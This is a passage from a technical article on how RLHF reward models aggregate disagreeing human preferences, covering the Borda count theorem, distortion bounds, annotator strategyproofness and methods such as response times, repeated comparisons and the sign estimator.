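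The annotator's instructions can also be hidden context. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others chose the less harmful one, and developers often train on both sets together. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect with jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 4 per cent of these prompts. The figure was 52 per cent for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons, and 25 per cent for a model trained on both sets, which had no information about which instruction lay behind each choice.

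Their main example is an imaginary chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. The company asks users which answers they prefer, and most users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The low-income minority may be unable to afford college without that information.

Suppose that mentioning the grant lowers the reward by 1 for 80 per cent of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20 per cent. The average reward rises by 1.2. But under the Bradley–Terry model, users choose the answer that mentions the grant only 41.5 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores that answer lower and the trained chatbot leaves the grant out. The share would still be 41.5 per cent if the minority gained 100 instead of 10.

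### The Borda count theorem

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training ranks responses by their Borda count. For $n$ possible responses to a prompt, the Borda count of response $a$ is

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b),$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of all annotators' choices that favour $a$ over $b$. It is the average probability that $a$ beats a rival. In elections, the Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, which produces the same order.

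The proof is short. When the loss is at its minimum, each response's predicted wins equal its observed wins. If annotators compare every pair equally often, this means that

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \mathrm{BC}(a).$$

A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of winning against each rival, so the left side is larger for it, and the right side must be too. The scores and the Borda counts therefore rank the responses in the same order, regardless of why people chose as they did.

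The theorem assumes unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to give every response any score. It predicts the order of the scores but not their sizes. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) extends the theorem to DPO, whose induced reward has the same order. The paper also allows some responses to appear in the data more often than others, as long as the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. The Borda count then becomes a weighted average of win rates, with more weight on wins against common rivals.

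### When the ranking matches average reward

If everyone has the same latent reward, the Borda count ranks responses by that reward. When people differ, it can still rank responses by their average reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it does so if individual deviations from each response's average reward are independent across responses and all follow the same distribution, apart from some unusual distributions. Thurstone's simplest model meets this condition.

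Disagreements about values usually aren't independent and identically distributed. Someone who dislikes one long answer probably dislikes others too, so the deviations aren't independent. In the college example, they also have different distributions, because a few people depend on the grant information and everyone else finds it a slight nuisance.

The minority loses because the Borda count gives too little weight to very strong likes and dislikes, compared with average reward. If each person always picks the response they prefer, a response's Borda count is the average of the percentile ranks people give it. A low-income student who ranks the grant answer above 95 per cent of the alternatives contributes 0.95, whether the grant is worth a little to that student or determines their whole education.

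Siththaranjan and colleagues checked that a trained network behaves this way. Their options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its number. Above 0.8, half of the people valued an option at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so its average reward still equaled its number. The network's score closely matched the Borda count, rising until 0.8 and then dropping sharply. Option 1 had the highest average reward but the same Borda count as option 0.45.

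### Why comparisons cannot recover the average

A better loss function would not solve the problem, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to determine which option has the higher average reward. The first section ended with a divided population that chose A over B 75 per cent of the time, although B had the higher average reward. A population in which everyone mildly favours A would produce the same data. Any method that uses only these data must rank A and B the same way for both populations, so it will be wrong about one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result for people who choose without noise.

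Shirali and colleagues prove the stronger result that, for a wide class of models of noisy choice, including Bradley–Terry, no fixed number of anonymous comparisons guarantees that a method will rank options by average reward better than guessing would. In one of their proofs, they take any population, multiply everyone's rewards by 100, and add 99 indifferent people for each original member. The average rewards stay the same, but 99 per cent of the choices are now coin tosses. With larger multiples, the data get arbitrarily close to an even split on every pair. The same happens to a population whose average rewards run in the opposite order, so the data from the two populations become nearly indistinguishable.

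These are worst cases, and ordinary populations may be much easier. Shirali and colleagues also simulated three kinds of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained Llama-3-8B on their pooled choices. The resulting reward model matched the average reward on 90 per cent of test pairs, but DPO's induced reward matched it on only 67 per cent. Developers can do better if they know which choices came from the same person or the same kind of person.

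### The medium-length summary

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which the reward model favours a compromise that has the lowest average reward. Three equally large groups want summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Borda count | 0.498 | 0.503 | 0.498 |

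When annotators compare medium with short, groups 1 and 3 each favour medium by 1 and choose it 73 per cent of the time. Group 2 favours short by 3 and chooses medium 5 per cent of the time. Medium therefore wins narrowly, with 50.3 per cent of the choices, despite group 2's stronger preference for short. By symmetry, medium does equally well against long, and short and long split the choices evenly.

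Shirali and colleagues call this mediocrity promotion. However, the fitted reward for medium summaries is only 0.013 above the others, and the effect of that margin depends on how a developer uses the score. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes all three lengths equally often, the trained policy would write medium summaries 1.14 times as often as short ones. A policy trained on the average reward would write short summaries 28 times as often as medium ones. In this case the reward model mostly fails to capture two strong preferences, and it rewards the compromise only slightly more than the alternatives.

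### Changing the alternatives

The weights in the Borda count come from the data collection, so a developer can change the ranking without changing what anyone wants. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups have these rewards:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

People choose B over A 50.2 per cent of the time. They choose A over C 57.5 per cent of the time, but B over C only 52.0 per cent, because group 1 dislikes B so much. Comparisons with C therefore help A more than B. If A and B are equally common in the data, B ranks first when C makes up 2 per cent of the responses, but A ranks first when C makes up 4 per cent. More data won't settle which is better, because each ranking is correct for its own mix of responses.

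The learned ranking also contradicts the majority's choices here. In every pair, most choices go to the response with the higher average reward, yet A still ranks above B when all three responses are equally common. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. If everyone chose less consistently, with the factor $k$ falling from 1 to 0.5, B would return to first place even though nobody's rewards had changed.

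A developer can easily make such a change by accident. Adding responses from a weaker model, or removing near-duplicates, alters the mix of rivals.

### The Pew surveys

Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens with real opinions, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They sorted respondents into three groups by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for an answer from how often the group gave it. They then calculated the average reward and the Borda count from these estimates.

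In one example, 5,101 people were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, though it was each group's second or third choice. Average reward ranked "not at all likely" first. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability from some answers to others changed the Borda winner.

Some change in sampling could alter the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20 per cent of the total) and the top answer for 136 (9 per cent). For half of those 306, shifting less than 23 per cent of the probability was enough to change the ranking. But Shirali and colleagues report that the Borda count and the average reward gave the same ranking for most questions, possibly because the three groups often answered alike.

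The surveys are an imperfect stand-in for preference data. Respondents didn't compare pairs of answers, and a question about someone's car-buying plans concerns a personal choice, not a response that a chatbot might give to everyone. The analysis also assumes that each party has a single reward, which repeats within each party the assumption being tested. The results make it plausible that the choice of alternatives sometimes matters but usually doesn't, though they can't show how often it matters in chatbot training.

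### Worst-case losses

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how much these errors could reduce average reward. They assume that each person's reward lies between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with consistency factor $k$. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward of the policy the method produces, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the best policy for that population would give users twice the average reward they get from the method's policy.

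Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee less than

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}},$$

however many people take part. If people pick the worst possible response over the best one time in a hundred, $k$ is 4.60 and the bound is 2.34.

The number comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Suppose that most people give one response a reward of 0 and every other response 0.01, while a small minority gives the first response 1 and the rest 0. The majority's preference moves their choices only 1.15 percentage points from an even split. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong, but it moves their choices 49 points, only 43 times as far. If the minority makes up about 2.3 per cent of people, the two effects cancel and every pair splits evenly. No method can then pick out the minority's favourite, although its average reward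 is 2.34 times that of any other response.

Nash learning, Munos and colleagues' method in which two policies compete to write the preferred response, achieves this bound exactly. Standard RLHF does worse. Without a KL penalty, its distortion at $k = 4.60$ is more than 2.34 and at most 5.5. With a limit on how far the policy can move from the reference model, its distortion can grow exponentially with $k$, and has no upper limit if the developer can choose the comparison pairs arbitrarily. DPO has the same problem in this analysis.

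The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the policy. Suppose 96 per cent of people value response C at 1, A at 0.22 and B at 0, while the other 4 per cent value B at 1 and A and C at 0. Nearly all the comparisons involve C. B beats C 4.9 per cent of the time and A beats C 4.6 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores B above A. If the reference model almost never writes C, the KL limit keeps the policy from writing it much either. The policy then writes B rather than A, though A has five times the average reward and would win 70 per cent of direct comparisons.

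Gölz and colleagues don't know how badly RLHF can perform when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, which is closer to what many developers do, so their exponential result is more a warning about reusing old or borrowed comparisons than a forecast for every model. The same reasoning applies to Arena's leaderboard, which fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to votes from people with very different tasks. Arena also collects extra votes on new and highly ranked models, and the mix of opponents can affect the ranking.

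A model can serve people well on average and still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) notes that the guarantee for Nash learning applies to the population as a whole, not to each group within it.

### Reasons to misreport

Under the Borda rule, people can sometimes get a better result by lying. Suppose five annotators compare three responses. Three rank them B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C, so they disagree only about A and B. If everyone answers honestly, B wins 80 per cent of its comparisons and A wins 70 per cent. If the two who favour A claim to prefer C to B, B's share falls to 60 per cent and A ranks first.

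*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods designed for annotators who disagree. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do. The paper shows that two existing methods are not strategyproof, and that with one of them, a single dishonest annotator can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, the annotator pulls the policy in their own favour by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

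A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting their preferences. With $m$ annotators, such a method can achieve no more than $1/m$ of the best average reward in the worst case. The proof uses a classic result that a strategyproof voting rule must either obey one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. Under extra assumptions, Kleine Buening and colleagues get close to both strategyproofness and the best average reward by estimating each annotator's reward separately and taking the median, which limits how much any one annotator can gain by exaggerating.

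*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof if annotators choose with perfect consistency and the finished model faces the same pairs as they did. This is more reassuring than the example with five annotators because the model uses the scores differently. In the paper's setting, it picks between two responses at random, using the fitted probabilities, so a false answer only moves those probabilities against the preferences of the person who gave it. In the five-annotator example, the policy always writes the top response, so a small lie can change everything it writes. Heavy optimisation against the reward model is closer to the five-annotator example.

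All of this concerns what annotators could gain. A campaign group that submits feedback through a public chatbot has more reason to care which response wins than a contractor paid by the hour, who has little to gain either way.

### Which ranking should a developer want?

The Borda count has so far been judged against average reward. Shirali and colleagues defend that standard on the grounds that the zero point of each person's reward is arbitrary. Suppose one person gives X a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 2, and another gives X 5 and Y 4. A developer who wants to help whoever does worst would choose Y, since its lowest reward is 2 and X's is 0. Now add 10 to both of the first person's rewards, which changes none of that person's choices. The lowest reward is now 5 for X and 4 for Y, so the developer would choose X. The average favours Y by 0.5 both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that,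 under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards always rank the options the same way after such shifts, and in most cases they see no good reason to weight people unequally.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends the same target with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem assumes that both individual and social preferences over risky prospects satisfy the usual axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that society treats people symmetrically and is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. Under these assumptions, society must rank prospects by the sum of individual utilities.

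Neither argument settles how to compare the strength of different people's preferences. Comparison data can identify only the product of a person's reward gap and their consistency $k$. Suppose two people care equally about opposite answers, but one picks their favourite 99 per cent of the time and the other 75 per cent. Their fitted gaps are 4.60 and 1.10, so the average favours the more consistent person's answer as if that person cared four times as much. Shirali and colleagues avoid this by fixing $k$ at 1 for everyone. If each person's scale were as arbitrary as their zero point, Shirali and colleagues' argument would rule out the average as well. Gölz and colleagues keep every reward between 0 and 1. This limits how much any one person can count, but it is a decision about fairness that comparison data can't confirm.

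Using the average reward can also let people with extreme preferences decide the outcome. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90 per cent of people slightly prefer a response that the other 10 per cent find offensive. The majority gains 0.5 from it and the minority loses 10.5, so the average reward favours the inoffensive response, even though 56 per cent of choices favour the offensive one. That seems a good result if the offensive response is a slur, but the average would also reject an accurate account of a historical event if a small group disliked it as strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The Borda count limits each person's influence, however strong their preferences, which protects users from fanatics but also causes it to fail the low-income students.

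Some researchers would protect the worst-off group instead. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) warns that a single reward can follow the majority and completely ignore a minority group, and proposes training for the group that does worst. If 0 marks each group's least favourite length, a developer with this goal would also choose the medium-length summary, because medium is the only length that no group likes least. Whether the reward model made a mistake in favouring medium therefore depends on which target one accepts.

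Shirali and colleagues' objection about zero points applies to such a rule, but a developer can answer it by measuring everyone from a common baseline. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the reward a person would get if the model picked between the two responses at random. They then maximise average reward, provided nobody falls below a chosen floor. A floor of zero, meaning that nobody does worse than random, also has the advantage of not depending on anyone's scale, because multiplying a person's rewards by ten can't turn a gain into a loss.

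They tried this on choices between chatbot responses by 2,387 annotators, describing each annotator's preferences with 15 features. Ordinary pooled RLHF and the policy with the best average reward each left some annotators worse off than random. Floors removed the worst losses but lowered the average reward, and stricter floors lowered it more. Most of this drop came from a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with almost everyone else's. A rule based only on the worst-off would give those few people even more influence.

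Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice of rule is a social and political question, and that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight. It seems better to choose the rule according to the stakes than to use one rule for everything. A compromise on the length of a summary does little harm. But when a sentence that most people would skip could help someone finish college, a rule that protects the worst-off users or maximizes average satisfaction serves users better than one that counts how often a response wins. A developer can't apply either of those rules using anonymous comparisons, because both require knowing which choices came from the same person or group.

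## What extra information tells noise from disagreement?

Suppose 1,000 people each compare responses A and B once, and 500 choose each. Everyone may be undecided, and would pick A on some days and B on others. Half may firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. Or nobody may have a preference, and people click at random because the form requires an answer. A developer should average out the wavering in the first case, give the two camps different responses in the second, and rewrite the question in the third because nobody can answer it.

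Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices cannot separate the three cases, however many people take part. They assume that each person, if free to answer as they liked, would say A, B or neither with probabilities fixed for that person. "Neither" covers ties, refusals and options the person can't compare. They also assume that someone whose answer is "neither" picks A or B with equal probability when forced to choose.

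Three quantities then describe a question. The overall lean, $\mu$, is the share of choices for A minus the share for B. Lasting disagreement, $\tau$, is the variance of that lean between people. Missing preference, $\alpha$, is the share of answers that would be "neither". The share of forced choices that go to A is $(1+\mu)/2$, which doesn't depend on $\tau$ or $\alpha$. For a given $\mu$, any $\tau$ and $\alpha$ that satisfy $\alpha \le 1-|\mu|$ and $\tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2$ therefore fit the same data.

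| Cause of the even split | Forced choices for A | People who contradict themselves when asked twice | People who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is undecided | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps are certain | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Lopsided splits are ambiguous too. If A gets 70 per cent of the choices, everyone may pick A seven times in ten, or 70 per cent of people may always pick A while the rest always pick B. It could also be that 40 per cent always pick A and the other 60 per cent have no preference and pick at random, in which case nobody prefers B.

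### Asking twice and allowing people to abstain

The last two columns of the table show what a developer could collect instead. Let $p$ be one person's chance of choosing A, and $\bar p$ the average across people. Asked the same question twice, that person contradicts themselves with probability $2p(1-p)$. Two people picked at random disagree with probability $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. The second number exceeds the average of the first by twice the variance of $p$, which equals $\tau/2$. So

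$$\tau = 2\,\big(D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}}\big),$$

where $D_{\text{different}}$ is how often two people disagree and $D_{\text{same}}$ is how often one person contradicts themselves. If two people disagree 50 per cent of the time and one person contradicts themselves 10 per cent of the time, lasting disagreement is $2 \times (0.5 - 0.1) = 0.8$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two equal camps would produce these figures if each person picked their favourite about 95 per cent of the time.

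Both rates must come from the same questions. The ten people who repeated their comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* contradicted themselves 32 per cent of the time, and InstructGPT's annotators disagreed with each other 27 per cent of the time. Putting these figures into the formula gives a variance of −0.10, which is impossible. The formula also assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. People who remember their first answer and stick to it will look more certain than they are, so a developer who asks again after five minutes will overestimate lasting disagreement.

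Asking people the same question again can't separate the undecided from people with no preference, since both contradict themselves half the time. An option to abstain can separate them, because the share who take it is $\alpha$. But abstention alone can't separate the undecided from two camps that are certain of opposite answers, so a developer needs both repeated questions and an option to abstain. Training can also use answers that pick no winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of the Bradley–Terry model that handles ties.

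Measuring this for individual questions takes a lot of data. Suppose a developer sets cut-offs for $\tau$ and $\alpha$ to decide how to treat a question, and the true values lie at least 0.1 from the cut-offs. Saravanan and colleagues calculate that the developer would need about 15,000 repeated pairs, 61,000 single answers and 960 answers with an abstain option to guarantee the right decision on one question with 95 per cent confidence. These bounds are cautious. In simulations with 512 single answers and at most 64 of each other kind, the combined data reliably identified the right treatment, while single answers alone did little better than chance. But the simulated people followed the proof's assumptions exactly. With real annotators, a developer would probably have to pool similar questions.

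Lasting disagreement can come from differences in interpretation as well as in values. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" adds to $\tau$ just as someone with unusual tastes does. Similarly, $\alpha$ doesn't distinguish a person who finds two responses equally good from one who finds them impossible to compare.

### How many repeats reveal the average reward?

A developer who knows that two camps exist still doesn't know which cares more. To compare average rewards, the developer needs each person's reward gap, which is the log-odds of their choices. One answer per person reveals only the average of $p$. Two answers also reveal the average of $p^2$, three the average of $p^3$, and so on. The log-odds involve every power:

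$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{p^k - (1-p)^k}{k}.$$

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how far along this series a developer has to go. They assume that everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and everyone chooses with the same known consistency. The number of repeats needed per person then grows with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average reward that the developer wants to detect. Halving $\Delta$ therefore adds only a fixed number of repeats. With the obvious method of estimating each person's gap and averaging the estimates, halving $\Delta$ can quadruple the number of repeats, because the method has to cut off extreme estimates, which biases the average.

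One of their methods needs few repeats, averaging between 1 and 2.24 comparisons per person in simulations. The probability that a person picks A in all of the first $k$ comparisons is $p^k$, so a run of identical answers is direct evidence about the $k$th term. The developer draws the number of repeats for each person at random, usually one or two and occasionally many more, and gives extra weight to the later terms to compensate for how few people reach them. The method still needs many people, because the number required grows with $1/\Delta^2$.

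Even two or three answers can be hard to get from volunteers. Aiyer and Shao note that Arena's January 2024 dataset held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and users rarely answered the same question more than once. The limit on rewards also matters, because large gaps are hard to tell apart. In the divided population from the first section, the outcome depended on whether a minority preferred B by a gap of 8 or 15. People with either gap almost never pick A, so distinguishing them would take thousands of repeats from the same person.

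### Response times

People with stronger preferences tend to answer faster. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to estimate the average reward gap from a single anonymous choice per person.

The drift-diffusion model is a standard account of quick decisions in psychology and neuroscience. In this model, a person choosing between options A and B accumulates evidence as a running total that starts at zero. The total moves randomly but also drifts at a steady rate $v$, which represents how much more the person values A than B. The person chooses A if the total reaches $+b$ first and B if it reaches $-b$ first. A higher threshold $b$ represents more caution, since the person waits for more evidence before choosing.

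If we ignore decision times, the chance of choosing A is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with a reward gap of $2bv$. The times add information because a strong drift reaches the threshold sooner. The table gives the average decision time for each gap, as a multiple of an indifferent person's time.

| Reward gap | Chance of picking the favourite | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
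| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.91 |
| 2.71 | 94% | 0.65 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 0.13 |

Choices hardly distinguish a gap of 8 from a gap of 15, but the second person answers almost twice as fast.

The estimator turns each answer into a number and averages them:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, w_b(t_i).$$

Here $\hat\mu$ estimates the average drift, $z_i$ is $+1$ if person $i$ chose A and $-1$ if they chose B, and $w_b(t)$ is a weight that falls as the response time $t$ rises. For quick answers the weight is close to $b/t - 1/b$. With $b = 1$, an answer after 0.1 units of time counts as 9, one after 0.25 counts as 3, one after 0.5 counts as 1, and one after 2 counts as almost nothing. Echenique and colleagues prove that this is the only smooth weight for which a person's expected contribution equals their drift, whatever that drift is. One answer gives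 little information about one person's drift, but the errors cancel over many people, so the average approaches the population's average drift.

In the divided population, with $b = 1$, the majority's gap of 2.71 and the minority's gap of 15 become drifts of 1.35 and −7.5. The average drift is −0.42, so the estimator would rank B above A. If the minority's gap is 8 instead, the average drift is +0.28 and the estimator would rank A above B, but choices alone could hardly distinguish the two cases.

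The developer doesn't know $b$, but can estimate it from the fastest answers. Very quick answers are rare, and their rarity depends mainly on how far the total has to travel. With enough data, the developer could then find the option with the highest average reward. Gölz and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee this without response times.

All of this depends on everyone having the same threshold. If thresholds vary, the estimate of $b$ settles on the lowest one in the population, because the least cautious people produce the fastest answers. If careful annotators had twice the threshold of hurried ones, the estimator would count a careful annotator's strong preference less than half as much as the same preference held by a hurried one. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each observable group, such as users of a particular interface, and point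 out that the error is small if thresholds vary little. But annotators paid by the task have good reason to hurry, and some of their fastest answers will reflect carelessness rather than strong preference.

Response times also include reading time, and the basic method fails even if everyone spends a fixed time reading before they start to decide. Echenique and colleagues derive a correction for a fixed reading time but leave varying reading times to future work. This is a serious gap for chatbot data, where one annotator may skim two long answers while another reads every line. Because longer responses are harder to compare, the researchers also suggest adding a feature to the reward model that captures this effect on the drift.

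The experiments don't test this. In simulations that follow the drift-diffusion model, the error of a standard Bradley–Terry fit stopped falling as data accumulated, while the error of the new estimator kept falling. The real data came from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one after a delay of up to a year. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from all of that person's choices, averaged the results, and checked how closely each method could match that average using anonymous choices. With 5,000 choices, the estimate using response times pointed within about 4 degrees of the target and the standard one within about 7. Both estimates are close, and the task had only two features, reward size and delay. Nobody can yet run the same comparison on standard preference datasets for language models because they don't record response times,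 though logging them would take almost no effort.

### Two comparisons from the same person

A developer can record which comparisons came from the same person, rather than timing people. Shirali and colleagues correct DPO using pairs of comparisons from the same person, even if the two comparisons are about different prompts. A network learns to predict how likely one person is to give both answers, and the developer then enters the same comparison as both inputs. This gives an estimate of how much reward gaps vary between people. The researchers prove that standard estimation methods cannot get this estimate from anonymous data.

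The correction uses this variance to adjust the predicted share of choices:

$$P(A \succ B) \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is one person's reward gap and $\bar\Delta$ is the average. Suppose half of the annotators favour A by 2 and the other half are indifferent, so the average gap is 1. People choose A 69 per cent of the time. Standard training infers a gap of 0.80, while the corrected version infers about 1.01. The formula is an approximation around the average, so it works best when people's gaps don't differ much.

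The researchers tested a corrected version of DPO in a small artificial world with 40 prompts, 40 responses and three types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses, although two other groups of responses had higher average reward. The corrected version favoured those two groups, and more clearly so when the researchers made the correction twice as strong as the theory recommends.

A developer who knows the user types and gets one answer from each type for every comparison can use an exact method, which is to keep only the comparisons where all the types agree. The odds that everyone picks A rather than B are the product of each type's odds, so their logarithm is the sum of the types' reward gaps. The three groups in the previous section wanted summaries of different lengths, and their pooled choices narrowly favoured medium over short. If one person from each group compared those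 two lengths, all three would agree only 9 per cent of the time, but when they did, they would choose short, which has the higher average reward, 73 per cent of the time.

Throwing away 91 per cent of the data is wasteful, but Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind that trains the policy directly and finds the right answer must discard every disagreement. When they applied the method to the Llama-3-8B test from the previous section, agreement with the average reward rose by about four percentage points for both the reward model and DPO. They built the training data by drawing new answers from the simulated users until all three types agreed, which real annotators would not tolerate. A developer who can identify the types could instead train a reward model for each one and average their scores, which uses all the data but requires training and storing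 several models.

### Choosing among three responses

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can also reveal hidden groups with different preferences, even if each person answers only once and anonymously. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives an example with two groups whose preferences are exactly opposite. In any comparison of two responses, these preferences cancel out and the choices split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent.

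Suppose half of the people prefer long responses, with rewards of 3 for long, 0 for medium and −3 for short, and the other half have the opposite rewards. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50. But if people choose among all three, long and short each get 47.6 per cent of the choices and medium gets 4.7 per cent, because it is nobody's favourite. Indifferent people would choose each a third of the time.

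Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem from econometrics to show that three-way choices identify the whole distribution of tastes, and therefore the average. The theorem requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, such as length and relevance, with weights that differ between people. It also requires enough variety in the responses and an unlimited number of people. Chidambaram and colleagues report that training on three-way choices worked better than training on pairs, though annotators have to read a third response. The method also depends on the exact form of the randomness in people's choices, because it infers groups with different tastes from how the shares of three-way choices differ from what the formula predicts if everyone has the same taste.

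### Ratings against fixed standards

Comparing two responses doesn't show whether people think both are excellent or both are poor. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds two coarse ratings, called anchors, for each response. For example, one can record whether the response is at least acceptable and the other whether it is good.

Their reward model gives each response an average reward $r$ and a spread $s$, as in Thurstone's theory with unequal spreads. Comparisons alone can't determine these numbers, because doubling every average and every spread leaves all the predicted choices the same. The anchors, here "acceptable" (a reward of at least 0) and "good" (at least 1), supply two equations for the two unknowns. If 84 per cent of a response's ratings meet the first standard and 50 per cent meet the second, its average and spread are both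 1. If the figures are 69 and 50 per cent, the average is still 1 but the spread is 2, so opinions of that response differ more.

This works if "good" means the same to everyone. If some annotators are stricter than others, the model will treat their strictness as disagreement about the response. The spread also combines each person's inconsistency with differences between people, so anchors can't separate noise from disagreement unless the developer also asks the same people again.

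In the experiments, the comparisons came from four datasets with several judgments per pair, but the anchors came from another reward model or from AI judges. With the MultiPref data and a 3-billion-parameter model, adding anchors from one of the AI judges raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 71.7 per cent, the score of a standard Bradley–Terry model, to 80.4 per cent. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, accuracy fell slightly, from 59.3 to 58.2 per cent. Using half of the anchors gave nearly the full gain on RewardBench. The results show that a reward model can learn from a stronger model's ratings, which is useful and inexpensive. They are weak evidence that the learned spread matches how much people disagree, because the anchors meant to identify that spread did not come from people.

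### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* needs no extra data because it assumes that people's rewards are spread symmetrically around the average, with deviations of equal size equally common in either direction. Under this assumption, most people prefer the response with the higher average reward in every pair. The reward model learns scores that put the chosen response first as often as possible, instead of matching the proportions of choices.

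The sign estimator solves one of the previous section's problems, in which adding more of response C to the data moved A ahead of B. That example had two equal groups, so the rewards were symmetric around their averages, and the sign estimator would rank B first whatever the mix of responses in the data.

The method fails when its assumption does not hold. In the example about college applications, the sign estimator would follow the majority and give the answer that mentions the Pell Grant a lower score. It would also rank medium-length summaries first, as standard training does.

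The method has other limitations. In general, it recovers the order of the rewards but not the sizes of the gaps between them, though if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, it recovers the gaps up to one overall scale. The new loss changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise, so the researchers train on a smooth approximation. The method's error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes eight times as much data.

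The researchers tested the method on 43,834 comparisons between pairs of responses, made by 200 simulated people. GPT-4o-mini played each person, using a real person's answers to a long survey. The error in the direction of the average preference fell from 63 to 41 degrees, and the share of pairs that the reward model ranked against the average preference fell from about 12 to 8 per cent. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method can tolerate some departure from it. However, a language model playing 200 people may make them more alike than the real people are.

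The sign estimator also did better than a method that sorted people into groups using a record of which comparisons each person made. Using two groups improved on standard training, but using three or five gave worse results. Each simulated annotator had supplied only five comparisons, which is little evidence for assigning them to a group.

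## How are hidden factors and individual tastes inferred?

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't represent people's disagreement about that response, or the different criteria that different people and prompts call for. Several kinds of model therefore add a latent variable, an unobserved quantity inferred to explain people's choices. These models differ in what the variable describes and what data they infer it from.

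| Method | What the latent variable describes | What the model infers it from |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional preference learning | The range of rewards that one response might have | Pooled, anonymous comparisons |
| Variational preference learning | One user's taste | A few comparisons by that user |
| Low-rank models and PAL | One user's weights on dimensions that all users share | Comparisons labelled by user |
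| Latent Preference Coding and Variational Reward Modeling | The criteria that matter for a prompt | The prompt |

### A spread for each response

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who proved that standard training ranks responses by their Borda count, also proposed a partial remedy, distributional preference learning. It uses the same comparisons as standard training, but the network outputs a distribution of possible rewards for each response. In the simpler of two versions the distribution is normal, so the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a random draw from A's distribution exceeds a random draw from B's:

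$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

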